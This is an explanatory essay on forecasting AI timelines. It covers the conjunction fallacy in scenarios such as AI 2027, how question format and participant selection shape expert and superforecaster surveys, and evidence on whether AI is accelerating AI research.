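Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable. A war that follows the theft of an AI model by spies is less likely than a war from any cause, because a war could also start in other ways. People often judge the detailed version more likely anyway, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with a description of a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

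Tversky and Kahneman also tested predictions of real events. Each participant saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause, and estimated the probability that it would happen in 1983. The table gives the geometric mean of the answers.

| Participants | Outcome | Outcome alone | Cause added | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 3.1% |
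| 115 people at a forecasting congress | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union also invades Poland | 0.47% |
| The same 115 people | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices also rise dramatically | 0.36% |

Most of the people at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still made the mistake, and in one case the detailed version was rated more than three times as probable as the simple one.

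The experiments don't show which of the two estimates was wrong. Someone who read only about the suspension of relations may have given too low a probability because they didn't think of a crisis over Poland. A scenario can correct that oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they think relying on them to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the warning to futurists, who tend to add many details to their predictions.

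Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found that the effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. Imagining having an invented disease made students think they were more likely to catch it when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely when the symptoms were vaguer, such as an inflamed liver. A world run by superintelligence may also be hard to picture, so a story about one could raise or lower a reader's estimate of how likely it is.

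If the effect of added causes carries over to AI, *AI 2027* should make early dates seem more likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's three examples, adding a cause multiplied the estimate by between 1.4 and 3.4. Multiplying the odds of AGI by 2030 by the same amounts would raise a reader's estimate from 10% to between 13% and 27%. This is a rough guess, because the events in the examples were much less likely than 10% and the participants read a sentence rather than a long story. The effect may also be weaker on authors than on readers. Kokotajlo's median moved later by a year while he was writing *AI 2027*, although new evidence may have outweighed any effect of the writing.

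### Long chains and many paths

A sceptical reader might correct for a scenario's vividness by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give the whole scenario a chance of about 11%. That figure is correct if each 80% assumes the earlier steps have happened. If the reader judged each step on its own, the figure may be much too low, because the steps may have a common cause.

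Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress is easy. If it is, each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 65% chance. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 31%

which is almost three times the sceptic's figure. Each success is evidence that progress is easy, so by the time nine steps have happened, the tenth has a 94% chance. Many steps in *AI 2027* are probably related in this way. If AI gets good at coding quickly, then faster research, higher revenue and more interest from governments all become more likely.

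An outcome may also have many possible causes. If there are 20 independent ways for something to happen, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios underrate outcomes that can be reached by many paths, because each path looks unlikely. Superintelligence could arrive in 2027 without a Chinese theft or a committee vote, so the low probability of the whole story is a weak argument against the 2027 date. Common causes have the opposite effect here, because they lower the overall probability. If all 20 paths depend on one breakthrough with a 50% chance, the outcome's probability cannot exceed 50%.

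Scenarios probably make the events they describe seem too likely and the alternatives too unlikely, so they can bias a forecast in either direction. The effect on a forecast of AGI depends on whether the forecaster is thinking about one way AGI could arrive or all of them.

### Percentages and odds

The best experiment on answer format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of extinction by 2100, then asked people from the same sample to express that risk as a "1-in-X" chance. To guide them, it gave ten examples, including the chance that a coin lands on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million).

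| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

Most of the public have probably never estimated the chance of extinction, so they have to make up a number when asked. People who think in whole percentages can't go below 1% without answering zero. The examples in the second survey encouraged much smaller numbers, and both medians were close to the example about the president. Because that survey also changed the format, nobody can tell how much each change contributed. A commenter on the announcement suggested testing them separately by giving the same rare examples as percentages.

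The lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers sometimes take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Someone who makes that mistake when answering might write a large number to express a large risk, and so give too low an estimate. The paper recommends giving a probability in several formats. A good format can also prevent mistakes. In a question by Tversky and Kahneman about heart attacks among older men, 65% of students committed the conjunction fallacy when they answered in percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many out of 100 men fitted each description.

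The tournament's participants did not take the odds version. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format would have affected them less, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would matter, and imagined a thousandfold drop for superforecasters and a ten-thousandfold drop for experts. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, leaving the experts slightly less worried than the superforecasters. These reductions are hypothetical, but they illustrate how the format could change the gap between the groups as well as both estimates.

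Stating chances as odds probably matters less for dates, since forecasters usually give the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and most people understand that as one in two. But the AI researchers' median moved by 17 years depending on whether they were asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. The gap between Lifland and the expert panel, after the corrections for milestones and conditions, was also 17 years. Nobody has asked either of them both ways, so the format could account for some of that gap or none of it.

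### Predicting other people's answers

The expert panel's 23% for rapid progress was an expected share of panellists, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a probability until it corrected the mistake in 2025. The two numbers can be far apart. Imagine a panellist who sees a 10% chance that progress is rapid, in which case 70% of the panel would choose "rapid". Otherwise, 15% would choose it anyway, since experts rarely all agree. The share this panellist should expect is

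0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15% = 20.5%

or twice their probability of rapid progress. With the same assumptions, someone who is 80% sure of rapid progress should expect a share of only 59%. Predicting shares therefore makes unlikely outcomes look more likely and likely ones less so.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of economists and other groups, allows a rough comparison. It used similar descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, but asked for the probability that experts would judge each the best match. Economists gave rapid progress an average of 14% and superforecasters 12.6%. Both are well below 23%, as expected from the calculation. The surveys had different respondents, though, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

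Asking forecasters to predict one another can still be useful if they also give their own views. The 2022 tournament asked for both, using the reciprocal scoring that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes for questions nobody can settle soon. The institute changed how it described the 23% because of the panel's correction, but the correction could not show what probabilities panellists would have given if asked for their own.

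### Historical data beside the question

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust it too little. The economics survey prominently displayed historical data on the screen where people entered their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have "over-anchored" to these data, which might help explain why they forecast lower growth than some people in the AI industry did. The survey had no version without the data, so the size of any effect is unknown.

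Some of the reliance on history was deliberate. In their written reasons, economists often cited the time new technologies take to spread and historical base rates, meaning how often something has happened, or how fast it has usually gone, in similar past cases. Base rates often make estimates more accurate. People planning a project, for example, tend to underestimate its cost and duration because they think about its particular steps, and the record of similar projects gives a more realistic figure.

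Base rates work best when there are many past cases and nothing important has changed. American economic growth next year meets both conditions fairly well. If machines have surpassed people at most mental and physical work by 2050, growth that year will not, because no economy has ever had such machines. In that case, the forecast depends largely on which past cases are chosen. The last two centuries suggest steady growth, while a longer history that includes the change from farming to industry suggests that growth can speed up a great deal. Base rates are still useful for parts of the forecast that AI might not change much, such as how long governments take to approve a power plant.

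Anchoring on the past does not always make a forecast more cautious. The rate of economic growth has stayed roughly level, so someone who extends it predicts little change. METR's time horizons have doubled steadily, and extending that trend leads to very capable AI within a few years. *AI 2027* also relies on historical trends, but on different ones.

In the economics survey, showing respondents the data probably lowered their growth forecasts, perhaps by about a percentage point. A much larger effect seems unlikely, because respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey and had to give reasons. They also gave quite different forecasts for rapid AI progress after seeing the same data. Only an extraordinarily strong anchor could hide a belief in growth of 30% a year, the figure that some writers on transformative AI discuss. Showing the data to only a random half of the respondents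 would be an easy way to measure the effect.

### A model's output and its author's view

When forecasters publish both a model's estimate and their own, the two methods can be compared directly. Lifland's 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an adjustment makes sense. A calculated probability is valid only if the reasoning behind it is sound. A forecaster who takes this seriously needs a second estimate, for the case in which the reasoning is flawed, and weights the two:

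P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(flawed) × P(event if flawed)

Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that a model is sound. These made-up numbers produce a shift similar to Lifland's:

| Superhuman coder by the end of | Chance if the model is sound | Chance if it is flawed | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| 2029 | 58% | 25% | 48% |
| 2030 | 66% | 30% | 55% |

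The model's median is the end of 2028, but the forecaster expects slower progress if the model is wrong, so the combined chance reaches 50% only in early 2030. Someone who thought the model's errors were equally likely to go either way would become less certain without necessarily changing the median. Allowing for error usually raises a very low probability. If an argument puts a risk at one in a million but has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%, the combined risk is about 11 in a million.

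In August 2026, Lifland thought that his 2030 forecast for a superhuman coder had been better than the old model's 2028, and he again set his dates somewhat later than his new model's. He also worried that a shortage of training data would slow progress more than the new model allowed. Kokotajlo set his forecast a month earlier than the new model's because *AI 2027* had been tracking events fairly well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November, he and his co-authors all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast proves right, the old model's date for a superhuman coder will have been closer than Lifland's.

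The gap between model and judgment can be much larger when forecasters use someone else's model. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers put the superforecasters' predictions for some inputs, such as spending on AI, into Cotra's biological anchors model. This gave about a 20% chance that enough computing power for transformative AI would be available by 2050, and 61% by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives roughly 36% by 2070. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance when asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, defined by economic growth of more than 15% in a year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that the forecasters' overall timelines were longer than their inputs implied.

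Such growth requires enough computing power, but somebody must also build the AI and firms must use it. The organisers also kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need, so the superforecasters did not choose the model's most important input. In a separate question, the tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave probabilities of about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, close to the model's figures. Much of the ninefold gap for 2070 therefore probably comes from the strict economic definition rather than from distrust of models.

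Model builders don't always treat their output as a forecast. Epoch AI's 2023 model gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI with its default inputs, but *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* points out that those inputs only extended past trends and did not represent the staff's overall view. Lifland's model and judgment may have been so close partly because he helped choose the model's structure and inputs. If a result had seemed absurd to him, he could have looked for a mistake and changed the model. The superforecasters had no chance to do this with Cotra's model.

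## Does it matter who takes part?

Groups from different professions usually give similar forecasts when they answer the same questions about AI. On the expert panel, for example, the experts' median date for AGI is only three years later than the superforecasters'. Individuals within each group disagree much more than the groups do, so a forecast depends more on which individuals take part than on their profession.

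### Same questions, different groups

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compares forecasts from 2025 by four kinds of expert: computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers. It is a good test of whether the choice of expert matters because every group answers the same survey in the same weeks. Of 408 comparisons between two groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance. A few of the differences may be real, and groups of roughly 70 to 120 people are too small to reveal modest ones. But economists were not consistently sceptical and company staff were not consistently optimistic, contrary to what people often assume.

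Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts overall. They predicted less progress on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%, with no significant difference on the rest. A randomly chosen expert expects faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, and faster progress than a random member of the public about 58% of the time.

The differences also depend on the subject:

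| Forecast | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Public's median | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% | 10% to 40% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% | 10% to 50% |

Superforecasters predicted fewer than half as many driverless rides as the experts did, but almost twice the share of drug sales, so general caution cannot explain both forecasts. Most of these group medians fall within the middle half of the experts' forecasts.

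### Have superforecasters become less cautious?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the answers of the panel's superforecasters implied roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The comparison is loose because the 2026 question relies on a vote of the panel instead of Bostrom's judgment, and some of the superforecasters may be different people.

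Better evidence comes from two surveys, nine months apart, in which the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the ratings of people who took part both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

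The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose level 7, a technology of the decade, as the likeliest. In 2026, they most often chose level 8, a technology of the century, with 43% selecting it.

Many participants changed their ratings far more than these group averages changed. About 15% raised their rating by more than a full level, and 11% lowered it by more than a full level.

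Superforecasters were more cautious than the experts in 2022, but they now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, and they expect AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours two years earlier. Their caution therefore seems to have been mostly a starting point rather than a lasting trait, although they still expect AI to have a little less impact than the experts do. They had good reason to revise their forecasts, since a follow-up to the tournament found that both groups had underestimated progress up to 2025.

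Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

### FutureSearch and the *AI 2027* authors

*AI 2027* is a rare case of different people using the same model to answer the same question. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, and asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch to do the same. A superhuman coder had to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

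*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model that all the forecasters used. It starts with the date when AI beats nearly all human results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people spent up to eight hours. The forecasters then estimated how much more progress it would take to reach a superhuman coder. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for RE-Bench, so they disagreed about the remaining steps. The table gives their median estimates for those steps, in months at the 2024 pace of progress.

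| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working with large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Combining several projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

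The model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for what the model left out, they arrived at 2030, 2028 and 2033.

The largest disagreement was about work without ready-made tests. AI learns to code partly from automatic feedback, such as whether a program passes a test. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains FutureSearch's doubts about tasks that lack such feedback. If a project takes a human six months, people may need about that long to produce examples or check the AI's work, which would slow training. FutureSearch also expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the other two based their estimates on a fiftyfold fall.

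FutureSearch's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025) describes its forecast as about three times as long as the others. Counting from April 2025, FutureSearch's final median of November 2033 is close to three times as far away as Jurkovic's but less than twice as far away as Lifland's. A ratio of three fits the individual steps better. Without the step for longer tasks, the estimates add up to about 62 months for FutureSearch, 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic.

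Changing the people moved the forecast date by three to five years when the question and method stayed the same. Their backgrounds do not explain the shift very well, because Lifland is a superforecaster himself. The forecasters disagreed about how AI learns and how quickly it gets cheaper, and people with the same training can disagree about both.

Lifland and Jurkovic also disagreed with each other. In a separate model based on time horizons, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Both versions still gave a median of 2027, partly because a faster-than-exponential trend makes the required horizon matter much less. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland responded to feedback by revising the model they had shared with FutureSearch. The revision moved his median from 2028 to 2030, halfway to FutureSearch's.

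FutureSearch also expected delay because AI companies might prefer selling products to automating their own research. By October 2025, it saw only Anthropic focusing heavily on speeding up research. However, the scenario in *AI 2027* requires only one such company, and METR later reported that progress at Anthropic was twice the historical rate.

### Company leaders and the panel

The heads of AI companies have publicly predicted much faster change than the panel expects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* quotes several of them:

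| Leader | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI in perhaps five to ten years, possibly nearer five |
| Elon Musk, xAI | August 2025 | AI and robots replace all jobs by about 2030 |

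The panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. In 2025, the median expert expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow 2% by the end of 2030. That is well below the 6.8% implied by past growth, but still far from Musk's prediction. The leaders used their own definitions and did not give probabilities for most of these claims, so the gaps are only approximate.

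The leaders' knowledge of unreleased models could explain a gap of two decades only if those models changed a forecaster's whole view of what comes next. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that companies' internal models were about 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with six months near the top of their range, and even a full year's lead would not explain the gap by itself. Technical staff would also know about these models, yet the panel's industry members did not expect consistently faster progress than its other experts. This comparison is weak evidence because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

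Company leaders have missed some predictions about the next year or so, where inside knowledge should help most. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, shows that four of the five predictions settled by September 2026 had missed. Three of those four were predictions for 2025 by Amodei, Musk and Altman. The site picks prominent predictions, so this is not a fair sample of what company leaders say. Some of the predictions were also wrong only about timing. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, and it now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

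Commercial interest is another possible explanation, since predictions of imminent AGI can attract investors and staff. But people without such an interest can also expect AGI soon. Daniel Kokotajlo was already writing detailed forecasts of AI progress when OpenAI hired him, according to Astral Codex Ten. He broke with the company in 2024 and still expects AGI within a few years. People who worry about AI do not necessarily expect it soon. An author at Redwood Research thinks society is badly underprepared for powerful AI, but gave about a 6% chance that it would arrive by early 2027, as Anthropic had predicted.

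Neither knowledge of unreleased models nor commercial interest explains why the leaders of AI companies disagree with each other. They all have both, yet in August 2025 Hassabis thought AGI might take ten years. Commercial interest may still affect how confidently leaders speak in public. People who expect AGI soon may also be more likely to found or run a company that tries to build it, in which case their belief came before their commercial interest.

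### Who agrees to answer?

Both large expert studies started with a list of qualified people, most of whom did not take part. In 2023, Grace and colleagues offered AI researchers $50 to take a survey of about 16 minutes, and 15% of those they contacted did. The panel offers experts $2,000 a year for monthly surveys. By late 2025, 280 of the about 4,000 people on its organisers' list (7%) had completed a survey. The share was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for industry staff. People already invited also recommended others, which helped bring the total to 339.

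A low response rate matters only if people who respond think differently from those who don't. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on when people expected high-level machine intelligence.

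Forecasts differed more by where researchers had studied. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than those who took it elsewhere. Researchers in Asia were slightly less likely to respond, but correcting for that would probably move the overall forecast by less than a year. These results predate most recent progress in AI, so the regional gap may have changed since.

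People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to improve the world, made up 28% of the panel's respondents but 14% of those invited. The organisers defined these ties broadly, also counting anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received funding linked to the movement. Staff of leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of those invited.

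The organisers reweighted the answers to correct these imbalances, and the main results hardly changed. This does not prove that people with ties to effective altruism answer like everyone else. Reweighting reduced their share from 28% to 12%, or by 16 percentage points. If they gave AGI by 2040 a chance 20 points higher than everyone else did, the average would fall by only

0.16 × 20 ≈ 3 points

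The test therefore rules out a very large difference but not a moderate one.

Forecasts backed by the same funder still arrived at different dates. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Davidson built their models, also helped pay for the panel and the 2023 researcher survey. The resulting medians range from 2043 to 2116, though for different milestones.

Researchers' interest in the subject may predict their concern better than it predicts their dates. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought a lot about AI's risks gave a median of 9% for human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the risks may make people more worried, or worried people may think about them more. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because two breakdowns are hard to reconcile. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot about AI's social effects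 gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In the other, people who had thought more gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

### Individuals differ more than groups

Across the questions that asked for a range, the panel's organisers found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Since the four kinds of expert gave similar answers, most of that disagreement must be between people in the same line of work.

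Comparing medians in years gives a similar picture:

| People compared | Milestone | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts and superforecasters, 2026 | AGI | 3 years |
| FutureSearch and the two *AI 2027* forecasters, 2025 | Superhuman coder | 3 to 5 years |
| Researchers who studied in Asia and elsewhere, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 11 years |
| Lifland and the panel's experts, after matching the questions | AGI | 17 years |

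Profession and forecasting record would therefore explain only a few years of the 17-year gap between Lifland and the panel. Participation could explain much more if people with particular beliefs choose particular projects. A small team is especially sensitive to this. If three panellists were chosen at random, the chance that all three came from the quarter who expect the fastest progress would be

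0.25³ ≈ 1.6%

But people don't join small forecasting groups at random, since those who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend years modelling it. Consulting FutureSearch gave *AI 2027* a partial check on this, and FutureSearch's date was the latest of the three.

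## Do forecasters disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research?

Forecasters mostly accept that AI can speed up AI research, but they disagree about how much and how soon. The fast scenarios depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI. The leading companies already use AI throughout their work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, says that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration, while others see a "mundane extension" of older tools.

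### When the loop feeds itself

Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips stays the same. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But improvements get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of research each doubling takes.

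Let r be the number of doublings in software efficiency that come from each doubling of research input, counting all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers work on it, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

The threshold is r = 1, where every doubling takes equally long. With r = 2, each takes 71% as long as the one before, and with r = 0.5 each takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the total times are:

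| Gain in software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 8 times | 13 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| 16 times | 15 months | 24 months | 90 months |
| 32 times | 17 months | 30 months | 186 months |

With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. That is impossible, so r must fall as software approaches its limits. If r were below the threshold and AIs did ten times as much work as the people they replaced, progress would jump and then slow down again. A forecaster can therefore expect a large one-off speed-up without expecting an explosion.

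Steady progress in the past is compatible with r being above or below the threshold. If software efficiency triples each year while total research input doubles, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. If research input grows fivefold instead, r is about 0.7. The estimate therefore depends on what counts as input. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin repeats a researcher's remark that some work now takes an afternoon but took a year of a PhD a decade ago. Counting better tools as extra input lowers r, because it means that more input was needed to keep progress roughly constant. Anthropic's research team has also grown from tens of people to thousands without radically faster progress.

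### Experiments need scarce chips

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and automating their work does not produce more chips. Wiblin expects computing power to limit research even more once labour is abundant. He infers from the documentation for Mythos Preview that Anthropic already considers computing power more important than labour.

If research output depends equally on labour and computing power, and the chips stay the same, output grows with the square root of labour. Ten times as many researchers then do only about 3.2 times as much research. The threshold for r also rises from 1 to 2, so the fastest case in the table no longer accelerates, and every doubling takes six months. If neither input can replace the other at all, extra researchers eventually add nothing.

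Better software eases the shortage of chips, because an experiment that needs half the computation frees chips for another. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. An example in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports both sides. The company had a group of AI agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing. But their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where experiments cost far more.

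METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed, but its range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end would be consistent with compute limiting progress fairly strongly.

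### What forecasters expect

The expert panel took up AI research in its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the organisers designed the wave to elicit forecasts about this feedback loop. The results they highlighted concern its likely signs:

| Question | Recent level | Median expert's forecast |
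|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | – | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires with at most one year's experience at the top 15 technology companies | 7% | 7.8% at the end of 2040 |
| Value per employee of the top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030, $32 million by the end of 2040 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

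Value per employee would grow by about 7% a year until 2030 and 5% a year after that. This seems too slow for a forecast of runaway progress, although a company's value depends on much besides its research. Another answer suggests more automation. The median expert gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will have been valued at $10 billion or more by the end of 2032. The superforecasters' date was a year later.

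The panellists' reasons differed more than their forecasts. Some attributed weak entry-level hiring to AI tools combined with outsourcing to contractors, while others attributed it to the wider economy. Some saw high valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. Two people could therefore give the same forecast and hold opposite views on whether AI will speed up AI research.

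The coding forecast was soon out of date. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, the level the median expert had expected in 2030. One in four superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the 33% score meant five problems out of 15, and that the earlier models had already solved three between them.

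METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

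The question's conditions are hard to meet. Both groups thought the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, so most of the acceleration would have to come from software. By Epoch AI's growth rates, software accounts for slightly less than half of the growth in effective compute. For the total to grow three times as fast, software would have to improve more than five times as fast as usual. The two years must also end before 2029, so the acceleration would need to start by about the beginning of 2027. Someone who expects the loop to start speeding up progress in 2028 should therefore give a low answer.

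METR also asked how likely the threefold acceleration would be if AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. The gap between the groups almost disappeared, which suggests that they had disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These medians are fragile because only 18 people took part and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

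### Measuring the speed-up

The best-controlled evidence about coding comes from two trials by METR (2026). Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second trial began that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2x, and the new ones took 4% less, or 1.04x. Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer, so a small slowdown is possible in either group.

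METR thinks the second trial probably underestimated the benefit of AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

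Suppose a developer has nine ten-hour tasks that AI does not speed up and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. All ten take 110 hours without AI and 92 with it, an uplift of 1.2x. If the developer leaves the last task out of a trial, the trial shows no uplift. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took, because they worked on other things while waiting.

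Anthropic's figures are much higher than METR's and probably err in the other direction, by overstating the gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate of the uplift from Mythos Preview was about 4x. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the difference from METR's figures may still be real, because Anthropic's staff had a newer and stronger model than METR's developers.

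Google DeepMind has given two accounts that are hard to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

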